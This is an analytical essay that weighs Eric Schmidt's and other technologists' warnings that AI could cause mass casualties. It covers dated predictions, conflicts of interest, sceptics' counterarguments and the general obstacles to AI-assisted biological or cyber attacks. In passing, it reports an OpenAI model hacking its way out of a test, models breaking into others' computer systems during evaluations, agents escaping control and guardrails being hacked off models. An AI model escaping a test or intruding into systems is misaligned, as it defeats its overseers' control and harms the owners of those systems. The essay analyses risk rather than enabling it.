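# How credible are technologists' warnings that AI could soon cause mass casualties?

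## What Eric Schmidt claimed and how to test it

Since 2023, some well-known people in the technology industry have warned that artificial intelligence (AI) could soon kill large numbers of people. Others in the industry reject the idea. The dispute is mostly about large language models, AI systems that learn from vast amounts of text and can answer questions and write text and code. People in the field call them "models" for short, and call the most capable current ones "frontier models".

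Eric Schmidt, who ran Google from 2001 to 2011, gave one of the more specific warnings at the Wall Street Journal's CEO Council Summit in London on 24 May 2023. He called his concern about AI "actually existential", by which he meant "many, many, many, many people harmed or killed". He could see scenarios, "not today but reasonably soon", in which AI systems find unknown flaws in software or "discover new kinds of biology". He conceded that "This is fiction today, but the reasoning is likely to be true", and wanted society to be ready so that "evil people" could not misuse the systems when the time came. Information Age has the fullest version of his remarks. NDTV's version is nearly the same but differs in the number of times he said "many". According to Android Authority's *People could be 'harmed or killed' by AI without action* (2023), he offered no remedy and called the matter a broader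 question for society.

He also compared AI with nuclear weapons. Enriched uranium was scarce, he said, and "we are alive today because it was really hard to get that." The comparison implies that AI has no such bottleneck, and the strength of his warning depends largely on whether that is right. Someone who can freely get instructions for a weapon may still lack the materials or skill to make it.

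### The claim in parts

Schmidt put several claims into a few sentences, and they need not stand or fall together.

1. AI will find zero-days. A zero-day is a software flaw that the people who could repair it do not know about, which leaves it open to attack. This is easy to check: either a program's maintainers confirm a flaw that nobody had reported, or they don't.
2. AI will discover new biology. Taken literally, a harmless new enzyme would satisfy this. Schmidt evidently had worse in mind. Entrepreneur's *These Are AI's 'Most Obvious' Risks, According to Google's Former CEO* quotes him asking whether AI systems could one day "generate biological pathogens" that harm great numbers of people (they could not yet, he said). Checking it takes tests of what a model can do alone, and also tests of uplift, meaning how much better a person does at a task with AI than with other resources, usually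 the internet.
3. This will come reasonably soon. He gave no date in London, so nobody can mark this part right or wrong without borrowing a date from his later remarks.
4. Evil people will misuse it. Misuse here means harm that a person intends and uses AI to bring about. Testing a model cannot settle this. It depends on how many people want to commit mass murder, whether they can get hold of a capable model, and whether they are competent enough to profit from it.
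5. Many people will be harmed or killed. "Harmed" lets in a great deal. A cyberattack that cut off a city's electricity for a day would harm very many people and might kill few.

Four things must happen for AI to cause the harm Schmidt describes: it gains at least one of the two abilities, in software or biology, it does so soon, somebody misuses it, and there are many victims. If each has an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all four is about 41%. These numbers are only an illustration, and repeated attempts would raise the total because each one gives the later steps another chance to happen. Schmidt said that there are scenarios in which this happens, which almost no evidence could disprove, so it is more useful to ask how likely those scenarios are.

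In London, Schmidt described only the misuse of AI. The other way AI could cause disaster is loss of control, in which AI systems act against the intentions of the people responsible for them, and those people cannot stop or correct them. Schmidt discussed loss of control six months later, and some press coverage does not clearly distinguish the two.

### How many is "many"?

Scholars use "existential risk" more narrowly than Schmidt did, to mean a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects, such as a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. The AI company Google DeepMind used the term in a similar sense in an April 2025 paper, which described existential risks as those that "permanently destroy humanity", according to NDTV's *'There's Evidence': Ex-Google CEO Warns AI Models Can 'Learn To Kill Someone'*. An attack that killed a million people would easily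 meet Schmidt's definition but fall far short of the scholarly one.

Lawmakers, researchers and forecasters have since used thresholds that lie a very long way apart:

| Threshold | Deaths, roughly | Compared with the row above |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mass-casualty event, at the low end (some definitions also count serious injuries) | 50 | |
| Very large attack or epidemic | 100,000 | 2,000 times as many |
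| Global catastrophe: more than 10% of the people alive at the start of a five-year period | 800 million | 8,000 times as many |
| Human extinction | 8 billion | 10 times as many |

The definition of a global catastrophe comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which collects and studies predictions by experts and practised forecasters.

Schmidt did not say in London which row of the table he meant. The word "existential" and the nuclear comparison suggest a row near the bottom, but a later remark suggests one nearer the top. IBTimes UK's *AI in the Wrong Hands* reported that he told the BBC in February 2025 that he worried about a "Bin Laden scenario". Al-Qaeda's attacks of 11 September 2001 killed almost 3,000 people, which is much closer to the first row than to the third. Evidence that made an attack on that scale believable would do little to support a claim about the deaths of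 a tenth of humanity.

### What he said before and afterwards

Seven years before the London summit, Schmidt held nearly the opposite view. At Columbia University on 28 March 2016, when he was chairman of Google's parent company Alphabet, he told his audience that they had little to fear from AI. Roberts (2016), in *Google's Schmidt Says Computers Not a Threat to Humans or Jobs*, reported his reason: AI had made enormous progress but had now hit what Roberts paraphrased as a huge computational roadblock. In his view, AI solved problems well, but only after people had done the hard work of defining them. Schmidt also thought that AI might favour defenders in cyberspace, as a "defensive shield" that spots abnormal network activity, though he added, "We don't know yet."

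The roadblock did not last. In the spring of 2023 Schmidt said of the change that ChatGPT had brought, "I didn't believe this a year ago" (Fox Business, *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt calls ChatGPT 'watershed moment' for AI*, 2023). Changing one's mind when the facts change is reasonable, but Schmidt misjudged the field's speed despite having an unusually good view of it, and he could misjudge it again, this time by overestimating it.

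Schmidt spoke on 28 November 2023 at a conference in Washington held by the news site Axios. Axios (2023) summarised him as saying that guardrails, the restrictions that companies add to their models to prevent harm, "aren't enough" to control abilities that could endanger humanity within five to ten years. The Hill's headline, *AI could endanger humanity in 5 years*, dropped the upper figure. MeriTalk's longer account shows that Schmidt was answering a narrower question about when computers would begin to set their own goals. "I'm going to say it's five to ten," he replied. His example was a supercomputer that one day discovers access to weapons and may not tell its operators the truth. In the same conversation he said that "we're going to be fine for some years", complained that people who don't understand the subject get "completely panicked", and called the whole scenario theoretical.

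By May 2024, Schmidt's attention had moved to AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks in several steps by using tools such as a browser or a computer terminal. In *Mapping AI's Rapid Advance*, an interview for the magazine Noema, he and Gardels discussed a future in which millions of agents combine to solve problems and perhaps communicate in a language that people cannot follow. Schmidt thought people should consider shutting the agents down at that point, and he expected that future "within five years, not 10".

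In the Noema interview, Schmidt also gave his clearest account of how misuse might come about. He expected large Western companies to behave tolerably well, because they have shareholders and fear lawsuits, and to be tightly regulated eventually. He worried more about open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, run and alter. He said these spread everywhere at once, and listed China, Russia, Iran, Belarus and North Korea. This makes the comparison with uranium more precise. Training a frontier model takes advanced chips and billions of dollars, but that scarcity no longer protects anyone once the finished files are public. Jaworek, writing for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, reports the same fear about biology, that malicious users of freely available models might work out how to synthesise deadly pathogens, and that the harm might come "from some corner that we are not expecting".

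The most alarming headline came from a podcast of 14 November 2024. It is the full title of *Former Google CEO AI Warning* (Sherrer, 2024), which refers to a global catastrophe in five years. Schmidt's remarks were milder. He did name zero-day attacks, novel viruses and drone warfare as dangers, but the five years referred to the growth of the models, and his "actual fear" was that society would adopt AI too slowly to improve schools and health care. His numbers were also loose. He expected two or three more "turns of the crank", each multiplying capability by two, three or four, and concluded that the systems would become 50 or 100 times more powerful. His assumptions give a range from four times (two turns at a factor of two) to 64 times (three turns at a factor of four).

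A month later, on 15 December, he told ABC News that when a system can improve itself, "we need to seriously think about unplugging it." According to Confino (2024), in *Ex–Google CEO Eric Schmidt warns that when AI starts to self-improve*, Schmidt wanted "somebody with the hand on the plug" and wanted governments involved, because he thought technologists should not make such decisions alone.

Schmidt warned about misuse again in 2025. In the BBC interview that February, he spoke of "extreme risk" from extremists and from states such as North Korea, Iran and Russia (AI News, 2025). In March he published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, and Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argued that states should keep AI abilities that could serve as weapons away from rogue actors, much as they try to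 do with nuclear materials. They also described a form of deterrence in which great powers sabotage any rival's aggressive bid to dominate through AI, by cyberattack or, if necessary, by striking its data centres. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) objects that such deterrence threatens military escalation. If AI projects became hard to sabotage by quieter means, only ballistic attacks would remain as a threat, so a policy meant to prevent mass deaths from AI could lead to mass deaths in war.

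Schmidt's most widely repeated remark that year came from the Sifted Summit, a technology conference, on 8 October. Asked whether AI was more destructive than nuclear weapons, he said that AI has a proliferation problem, because people can hack models, "closed or open", to remove their guardrails, and that in training the models "learn how to kill someone". CNBC reported this first, and NDTV and others repeated it. Schmidt was describing knowledge that models absorb in training and that companies then block them from giving out. Information on how to kill one person is already easy to find, so the remark bears on mass casualties only if the models also hold knowledge that is both rare and usable. Schmidt gave no example of such knowledge.

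In December 2025 he told a Harvard audience that AI would be able to learn on its own within four years, while insisting that "this is not true today", as reported in The Harvard Crimson's *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt Warns AI Could Think For Itself* (2025). Set side by side, his dated predictions look like this:

| Said in | What he expected | When | Falls due |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| November 2023 | Computers set their own goals | Five to ten years | 2028–2033 |
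| May 2024 | Agents work together in ways people may not understand | Within five years | 2029 |
| November 2024 | Models 50 to 100 times more powerful | Five years | 2029 |
| December 2025 | AI improves itself without people | Within four years | 2029 |

The dates have not slipped, and none has arrived yet. But each row lists a different prediction, and none gives a date for the London claim about evil people, software flaws and new biology. Schmidt has not consistently argued for short timelines. At Davos in January 2026, he said that artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most intellectual work) would take longer than most experts think, according to El País' *Eric Schmidt* (2026).

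Many of Schmidt's public remarks in 2026 were about work. In London he had dismissed fears of large-scale job losses and predicted a shortage of workers for "at least the next 30 years". On 13 July 2026 he joined more than 200 economists, researchers and technology leaders in a statement warning of "large-scale job displacement", as Santa Barbara Independent's *Eric Schmidt, Santa Barbara Resident and Former Google CEO* (2026) reported. In an October podcast he estimated that a company of 10,000 employees might need "a couple of thousand" fewer, according to Hindustan Times' *Ex-Google CEO Eric Schmidt says AI could leave companies needing*. TechRadar's *Google's former CEO thinks AI has a marketing problem* reported his complaint that "Our industry does a terrible job of marketing our benefits".

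One apparent warning from 2026 is almost certainly old. In September several Balkan news sites, among them Dnevnik.ba's *Bivši šef Google* (2026) and Mondo's *Bivši šef Gugla upozorava*, reported that Schmidt wanted people to switch AI off once they could no longer understand it. Both credited the Times of India. The content matches the Noema interview point by point, with the same three trends in the same order, the recipes of 1,000 steps, the agent that studies chemistry and runs laboratory tests, the millions of agents and the private language. Noema's page of his articles, *Eric Schmidt*, dates that interview to 21 May 2024. The wording differs in one place, where Noema printed a question ("Pull the plug?") and the 2026 reports have a flat instruction. Noema edited the conversation for brevity, so the blunter version may come from a recording. The reports are therefore poor evidence that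 Schmidt grew more alarmed in 2026, and the "five years" they mention should be counted from 2024.

### His standing and his interests

Schmidt knows software and the software business very well. He was Google's chief executive for ten years and later executive chairman of Alphabet, from 2015 to 2017. Rai reports in *Traditional way of coding is over, says former Google CEO Eric Schmidt* that he has been programming for more than 50 years. He also chaired the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which gave him reason to think about hostile states. His word therefore carries some weight on zero-days, but less on pathogens, because his career has not been in biology or medicine and he is mostly passing on what others have told him about them.

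He also has money and commitments in the field. He is an investor in Anthropic, a leading developer of frontier models, according to Dünya's *Google'ın eski CEO'sundan yapay zeka uyarısı*, and he leads and has invested in the aerospace company Relativity Space. He co-founded the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington group concerned with technology and national security, with a former chief of staff to a US national security adviser. Fortune (2025) covered the group's AI exhibition that year.

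A sceptic could say that Schmidt's warnings about open-weight models suit his investment in a company that sells access to closed ones, and that his warnings about rogue states suit his defence work. The first charge fits his record only partly, because he has also promoted open models. In January 2025 he called on the United States to invest in open-source AI to compete with the Chinese developer DeepSeek (Nolan, 2025, *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt sounds the alarm over a 'Manhattan Project'*), and a year later at Davos he urged Europe to build its own open model. The second charge is harder to assess, because his defence work gives him an interest in such threats but is also how he would learn about them.

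## What other technologists say, and how far their word counts as evidence

Six days after Schmidt spoke in London, the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement. It began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and ranked that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers, investors and executives signed it (Lennard, 2026, *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*), including Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT (CGTN, 2023, *ChatGPT's human extinction threat 'overblown'*). The statement includes no date or probability for extinction, and no explanation of how AI would kill people.

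Later warnings were more specific:

| Speaker | Date | Harm | Time horizon | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic | July 2023 | Many more people able to mount large biological attacks | Two to three years | None given |
| Geoffrey Hinton, AI pioneer | After he left Google in 2023 | Human extinction | Thirty years | 10–20% |
| Jacob Coxon, formerly of Anthropic and OpenAI | September 2026 | AI "could kill us all" | End of the decade | None given |
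| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | September 2026 | AI kills all humans | Ten years | More than 10% |
| Amodei | September 2026 | A swarm of AI agents able to take over the internet | One year | None given |
| Altman and Elon Musk | September 2026 | Existential risk from AI that grows too powerful too soon | None given | None given |
| Coxon | November 2026 | "Highly dangerous, highly advanced AI systems" | End of 2027 | None given |

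Only Amodei's 2023 warning describes the kind of event Schmidt had in mind. In testimony to a US Senate subcommittee on 25 July 2023, he said that some steps in making a biological weapon required knowledge that couldn't be found in textbooks or with a search engine, and that AI models at the time could supply only part of it. He said models might be able to supply the rest within two to three years if progress continued.

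The other warnings are mostly about losing control of AI, and several are about human extinction. Someone may think a runaway machine could end humanity but have no opinion on whether a terrorist could use a chatbot to make a virus. So these warnings support Schmidt less than you might expect from their number.

Doyle, a commentator, reports Hinton's estimate as 10 to 20% over thirty years. According to Prospect, Hinton said on the BBC's Newsnight on 9 September 2026 that Hubinger's figure of more than 10% in ten years was "not unreasonable". The two fit together only if Hinton expects much of the danger to fall in the first ten years, or if he has grown more worried.

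### The Coxon and Hubinger episode

Coxon, who was 27, worked on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from vast amounts of data. He announced his resignation from Anthropic in seven posts on X on 8 September 2026. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence means AI far more capable than any person. He also wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the ...".

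That sentence reports what Coxon's colleagues believe, and as a former colleague he is a good witness to that. Hubinger, identified as Anthropic's alignment science lead in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), replied that Coxon was correct. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence, meaning getting it to do what its makers intend. Amodei said "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him", according to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), which puts the thread's views at 169 million within five days. Coxon also claimed that executives who sound calm in the press express fear in private, but outsiders cannot verify this, as *'Gambling With Our Lives'* (NDTV Profit, 2026) pointed out.

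The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) soon combined Hubinger's number with Coxon's date, telling readers that there might be a more than 10% chance of everyone dying before the next football World Cup. But Hubinger's estimate covers ten years, ending in 2036. If he had said exactly 10% and the risk were the same every year, the risk up to the summer of 2030 would be about 4%. Because AI is still improving, he would presumably put most of the risk later than that.

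Coxon had less inside evidence than his audience may have supposed. According to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, he told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors, but that he feared what would happen as the pressure grew. When CNN asked him how extinction might come about, he pointed to a recent case in which an OpenAI model had hacked its way out of a test. The science writer Philip Ball remarks in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026) that he could have made up the same story with no inside knowledge. He also complains that nobody asked Hubinger how he had arrived at his number. Both complaints seem fair. Coxon and Hubinger showed that some people inside these companies are frightened, but they gave the public little basis for judging whether those people are right.

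### Which claim each sceptic rejects

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology at New York University, answered Coxon within two days in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026). He accepts that the fear inside the companies is real but denies that it is well founded. Even if machines were superintelligent and wanted to take over, and nobody could unplug them, he argues, someone would still have to explain how that would lead to the death of every person. He says he has never seen a sophisticated explanation.

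But Marcus does expect AI to kill people. On 5 October, Moriarty (2026) reported in *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths* that he was warning of loss of life and calling for more regulation. In 2023 he described a worse possibility, in which somebody uses AI to manipulate markets, Americans wrongly blame Russia, and the quarrel escalates into nuclear war. "Extinction? I don't know", he added, in an interview that Briefly published as *Human extinction threat 'overblown' says AI sage Marcus*. A nuclear war could kill many millions, so his view is much closer to Schmidt's than the title of Moriarty's article suggests.

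Much the same is true of Steven Pinker, the Harvard psychologist. In an open letter in September 2026, he argued that people exaggerate the risk of extinction and that, in the usual stories, they confuse intelligence with a wish to dominate. According to IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险*, a Chinese report on the letter, the dangers he does take seriously are bioterrorism, cyberattacks and poorly restrained AI agents. Bioterrorism and cyberattacks are also Schmidt's two routes. Pinker wants careful safety engineering with independent oversight, and thinks doomsday stories don't help achieve that.

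Jerry Kaplan, an entrepreneur who teaches at Stanford, says extinction by AI is about as likely as a landing by hostile aliens. In Mounk's *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All*, he calls it "a made-up risk" but says biological warfare and possibly nuclear war are real ones. Ball wants urgent legislation against harms other than mass killing, among them fraud, child abuse images and deepfakes that subvert elections.

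Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, objects to how the press decides who is an expert. She told Prospect that "many different kinds of expertise" are needed to counter the power of technology companies. Her objection to taking the industry's word would apply to its reassurances as well as its warnings.

Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, is the only one of these sceptics who plainly rejects Schmidt's biological route. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) analysed transcripts of a podcast on which he treated AI-made biological weapons, rogue superintelligence and mass persuasion by AI as overstated risks that people can manage. He argued that countermeasures have followed every technological breakthrough, and that knowledge spreads too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead. TVW reports that he considers centralised control of AI by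 a few the biggest danger. His argument works better for persuasion, where one AI assistant can filter out another's messages, than for a contagious disease, because a vaccine developed after an outbreak cannot help the people who have already died.

### What the speakers know

Testimony is most useful when the speaker knows the subject, gains nothing by speaking, has given something up to speak, and has been right before. Hardly anyone in this debate meets all four criteria.

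Coxon and Hubinger know how quickly models are improving and how well their makers understand them. The number of deaths AI could cause also depends on how diseases spread, how terrorist groups recruit competent people and how fast engineers can restart a power grid, and people don't learn these things by working on AI. Marcus says the alarmed camp knows nothing about how war works. Amodei is a partial exception, since he has a doctorate in biophysics. Hinton has a Nobel prize for his work on AI, and Senator Bernie Sanders told Newsnight that you would have to be a "moron" not to listen to such people. But the prize doesn't make Hinton an authority on other subjects, and Ball objects that his claims about consciousness in AI dismay cognitive scientists.

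The sceptics have the same weakness, since none of them made a career in epidemiology or the study of terrorism. Pinker and Marcus study the mind, Bender studies language and LeCun builds neural networks.

Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, is closer to the subject, since he specialises in the security risks of new technology. He says quantitative forecasts of extinction are "better understood as prophecies", because each depends on untestable assumptions about how events will unfold. The Los Angeles Times article *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) quotes him and describes a study in which he and his colleagues examined nuclear weapons, pathogens and deliberate changes to the climate as routes to extinction. They could not rule out extinction, but found that anyone who attempted it would face severe obstacles. However, they were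 studying whether somebody could kill everyone, which is much harder than killing 100,000 people.

The insiders' testimony is therefore much better evidence about what AI can do, or will soon be able to do, than about whether anyone will use it to kill or how many would die.

### Whether the warnings are hype

Critics say that the companies gain from sounding dangerous, and one version of the charge is that it attracts investors. Paris Marx, a Canadian technology critic, makes this charge in the headline "Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World So It Can Fill Its Pockets". Marcus claims that venture capitalists invest billions more each time someone says AI will kill us all.

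The other version is about regulation. The computer scientist Andrew Ng argued in *The Psychology of AI Doom* (2025) that companies that train large models have pushed governments to put heavy burdens on their competitors, including those that release open-weight models. Lennard adds that talk of extinction is convenient while the public is turning against data centres and AI in classrooms.

The companies did have a financial motive. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) noted that Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public when Coxon resigned. Amodei has also given warnings that go beyond his company's data. Futurism's *AI Expert Says It's Time to Stop Freaking Out* contrasts his talk of mass job losses with a finding by Anthropic's researchers of "no systematic increase in unemployment" among the workers most exposed to AI. That finding covers only the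 past, so his prediction may still prove right.

Other evidence fits poorly with the charge that the warnings are a sales campaign. AI shares fell during the September warnings, as Lennard herself concedes. But the warnings did no lasting damage. Two months later Anthropic sold shares at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026). In a leaked draft of its prospectus, Anthropic warned investors of "existential risks to humanity", the Los Angeles Times reported. That proves little either way, because companies list every danger they can think of in such documents to protect themselves from lawsuits.

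The industry's own political spending is evidence against the charge that technologists want strict rules in order to crush competitors. According to the show notes for Shapira's *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave money to Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict AI rules, and backed out of a second gift of $25 million only in the autumn of 2026. Someone with that aim would be unlikely to fund a campaign against such rules. But a large company might still prefer mild national rules that it can afford and a start-up can't.

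The best answer to the charge of insincerity is that technologists feared AI before they had chatbots to sell. In Mounk's *Sebastian Mallaby on AI Safety and the Race for Superintelligence*, Mallaby, who has written a history of Google DeepMind, recalls that the two scientific founders of the company, which dates from 2010, met at a lecture on AI safety. Musk was saying that AI terrified him by 2012, and his early talks with Altman about founding OpenAI in 2015 were all about safety.

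In 2023 Marcus asked the signatories of the extinction statement, "why are you working on this at all?" One answer comes from Coxon, who says many people at OpenAI haven't really taken in what is at stake. He says those at Anthropic have, but they believe nobody else will act responsibly, so they must get there first. That belief is convenient for anyone who wants to keep building AI, but they may hold it sincerely.

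### Who has acted at a cost

Several people have left good jobs over safety. Doyle lists Hinton, who left Google in 2023; Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in 2024 complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products"; and Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards team at Anthropic and resigned in February 2026 to study poetry. A desire to hype a company's products is a poor explanation for warnings from people who quit the company. It also doesn't explain warnings from university researchers such as the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who has warned about AI for years.

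Coxon's sacrifice was real but smaller than it first appeared. According to Mint, he left Anthropic after four months with no shares, because employees must stay for six months to own them. But he kept his OpenAI shares. At Stanford on 9 November he called them "blood money" and explained, "I like money, bro." After some days of ridicule he promised to give their whole value to AI safety organisations, The Standard reported. He now hopes to work for a non-profit, perhaps on AI safety, and there is money in that field too. Marcus estimates that the alarmed camp has attracted close to a billion dollars in funding, perhaps more. Some sceptics also earn money from their views. Carissa Véliz, an Oxford philosopher who calls predictions of doom guesses influenced by what people want, has just published a book about prediction.

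The companies have lately borne some costs as well. Anthropic and OpenAI both paused some of their evaluations in the summer of 2026 after their models had broken into other people's computer systems, Fortune reported. In September OpenAI paused the training of its latest models, according to the Associated Press. It then announced that it would not release its newest model because of safety concerns, Singal recounts in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony*. Such delays cost a company revenue and help its competitors, which makes them better evidence than a signature on a statement. A cynic could answer that calling a model "too dangerous to release" is also excellent advertising. The companies had more ordinary reasons too, since more break-ins would have brought lawsuits and angry regulators.

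Resignations and pauses are evidence that people believe their own warnings, but they don't make the warnings true, because sincere people are often wrong. Doyle mentions Guy McPherson, an ecology professor who predicted that there would be no humans on Earth by 2026. The pauses also concerned agents that hacked computers and escaped their developers' control. They show that OpenAI and Anthropic worry about that, but we learn very little from them about whether a model could help someone start an epidemic.

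### How earlier predictions have fared

The sceptics have been poor at predicting what AI would be able to do. The blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander, who puts the chance of human extinction from AI at 20%, reviewed Pinker's record in a reply to his open letter. In 2019 Pinker began to doubt that models would become much more intelligent. In 2022, during a public argument over whether larger models would overcome failures such as being unable to add one trophy to two, he guessed that they would not. The next generation solved that problem easily. In 2023 he observed that models could not work out that a person alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon, and wrote, "I doubt it will improve exponentially." Alexander is an opponent and chose the examples, but Pinker has since admitted that he underestimated language models.

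Marcus did little better. In Carnegie Council's *Time for an Honest Scientific Discourse on AI & Deep Learning* (November 2021), he recommended that people stop focusing on large language models "altogether", and said that the problem of their toxic output was "never going to be solved". Within two years these models were at the centre of the industry. He could fairly reply that he meant they would never become trustworthy general intelligence, which people still dispute.

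Part of Pinker's case holds up despite his bad forecasts. He argues that increasing intelligence doesn't lead to unlimited power, because any intelligent system can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander answers that models which improve at one task tend to improve at the others, and cites research in which a single factor explains about 80% of the variation in their scores. This is a good reason to expect GPT-7 to be better than GPT-6 at all kinds of tasks. But it doesn't answer Pinker's point about experiments, and anyone who wants to make a new pathogen has to do them.

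The alarmed camp has made fewer predictions whose deadlines have passed. Amodei's two to three years ran out between July 2025 and July 2026. He predicted an ability, which only tests can confirm. Nobody is publicly known to have carried out a large biological attack with AI's help, but that doesn't refute him, because he didn't predict an attack. Marcus was alarmed about other dangers in 2023. He told CTech (2023) that deepfakes would help criminals extort money, that medical misinformation would lead some people to take the wrong medicine or even die, and that stock markets might crash. He gave no dates, and so far the warning about crime has held up better than the one about markets.

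Amodei's one-year deadline for the swarm that could take over the internet is next, in September 2027, and Coxon's deadline for highly dangerous systems follows in December. Both are again predictions of capability. Neither man said what would count as his prediction coming true, so each could claim afterwards to have been right.

Nobody in the table has predicted mass deaths by a date that has already passed. The forecasts whose dates have passed support those who expected AI to improve quickly, which should make people slower to dismiss Schmidt's claim that the abilities will come soon. They are little evidence about whether many people will then die, as he also claims.

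### Where the two sides part

Koçak and her colleagues tried to find out what the disagreement is about. They used several language models to break arguments from 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast (2018 to 2026) into separate premises, then compared optimistic arguments about existential risk with pessimistic ones. When two arguments conflicted, they looked for the root disagreements, those that would remain even if the speakers settled all the others.

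About 40% of the roots of disagreement were causal, meaning the speakers disagreed about what leads to what. Another 26% were forecasts, and 11% concerned values. Only 19% concerned present facts, although facts made up 39% of the premises in the arguments. The comparison of LeCun with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can keep a superintelligence under control permanently, is typical. Both regard extinction as unacceptable and agree on what AI can do now, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up and whether humanity could recover from a failure.

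Podcast guests are not a fair sample of experts, and language models did most of the sorting, though two human reviewers who checked 200 of the arguments had no objection to 196 of them. The study also covers existential risk in general, not biological attacks in particular. Still, if the sides mostly agree on present facts and on values, asking which is more honest or more distinguished won't do much to settle the dispute. It matters more whether the causal steps hold, and Koçak and colleagues found that speakers never stated about a third of their causal premises. Schmidt leaves out practical steps, such as how someone with instructions for a pathogen would grow and spread it.

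## How AI could help people kill on a large scale

Six things have to happen before someone kills a great many people with AI's help. The person must want mass death and seriously attempt it. They must then gain the ability, get past the safeguards and carry out the attack. Finally, the harm must spread before anyone contains it.

AI could do most to increase people's ability to kill on a large scale. A model can explain a difficult paper, plan an experiment or suggest why the last one failed. It might also help somebody organise a long project, including getting past safeguards and carrying out the attack. AI has much less to do with the wish to kill. So far that wish has always come from humans, and Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* notes that there is no public evidence of an AI agent starting a biological weapons project on its own. But AI might lead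 more people to attempt an attack by making weapons look easier to build. Whether the harm can be contained depends mostly on the kind of weapon and on how doctors, engineers and governments respond.

Turning an idea for a biological attack into a real one takes a good deal of work. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) lists the steps, following Sandberg and Nelson: the attacker starts with a pathogen's genome, turns that data into something alive, grows and tests it, and then disperses it. Of these, only the genome is purely information. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, says in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that making a virus isn't as simple as putting genetic material into cells and hoping for one.

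Martin Pačesa, a professor at the University of Zurich, thinks the materials for biological weapons are a bottleneck because they are hard to get, like the uranium in Schmidt's example. He thinks someone who already had the materials and facilities would gain little from AI, according to Digi24, a Romanian news site that relayed a Guardian article.

Others think that attackers mainly lack laboratory skill, some of which AI might supply. For *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a paper for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, Righetti (2025) interviewed experts in virology, biosafety and national security. Many of them thought that practical obstacles, such as getting materials and avoiding the police, were much easier to overcome than the laboratory work. The disagreement matters because AI can teach people but cannot supply them with controlled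 materials.

### Why contagion makes such a difference

If each person who catches a disease infects two others, one case leads to two, then four, and the twentieth round of infection brings about a million new cases. The attacker has to infect only the first few people. Real outbreaks slow down as people become immune or stay at home, and an outbreak dies out if each case leads to fewer than one new case on average. But a disease that spreads faster than that can reach people on other continents who had nothing to do with the original target.

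A poison harms only the people it reaches, so killing ten times as many people takes roughly ten times as much of it, delivered to ten times as many people. Toxins and non-contagious bacteria have the same limit. Righetti calculates that such weapons would cause 1,000 expected deaths a year only if more than ten attacks a year each killed over 100 people, and he doubts that societies would let this continue without responding.

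One exception is a very large release of a non-contagious bacterium, which could be as bad as a pandemic. A US government office estimated in 1993 that such a release over Washington could kill between 130,000 and 3 million people. But it would take about 20,000 times as much material as the anthrax letters of 2001 contained, and Righetti thinks only a group with a fair amount of money and staff could manage it.

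Katelyn Jetelina, an epidemiologist, writes in Portside's *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (2026) that viruses are seldom both very lethal and very contagious. Ebola can kill up to 90% of those who catch it but spreads only through close contact, while measles spreads more easily than any other virus but kills few of the people it infects. This is a fairly good argument against extinction but a weak one against mass casualties, because a disease that infected half of humanity and killed one in a thousand of those infected would still kill about 4 million people.

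AI has already been used to list possible poisons. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) describes how researchers reversed the goal of a drug-discovery system so that it looked for toxicity instead of avoiding it. Within hours it had listed tens of thousands of candidate poisons, some known and some new. But chemists knew of extremely toxic substances long before AI, and a longer list doesn't help an attacker with the difficult part, which is making enough of one and getting it to the victims.

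AI could do most of the work of attacking computer systems, because finding a flaw and writing code to exploit it requires no laboratory or materials. The code may even copy itself from machine to machine. But people die only if the damage has physical effects, for instance if a hospital can't treat emergencies, homes lose heating in a cold winter or a water company can't keep its supply safe. Hospitals have generators, and staff can run some equipment by hand. The harm also largely ends once engineers restore the service, whereas an epidemic continues after everyone knows about it.

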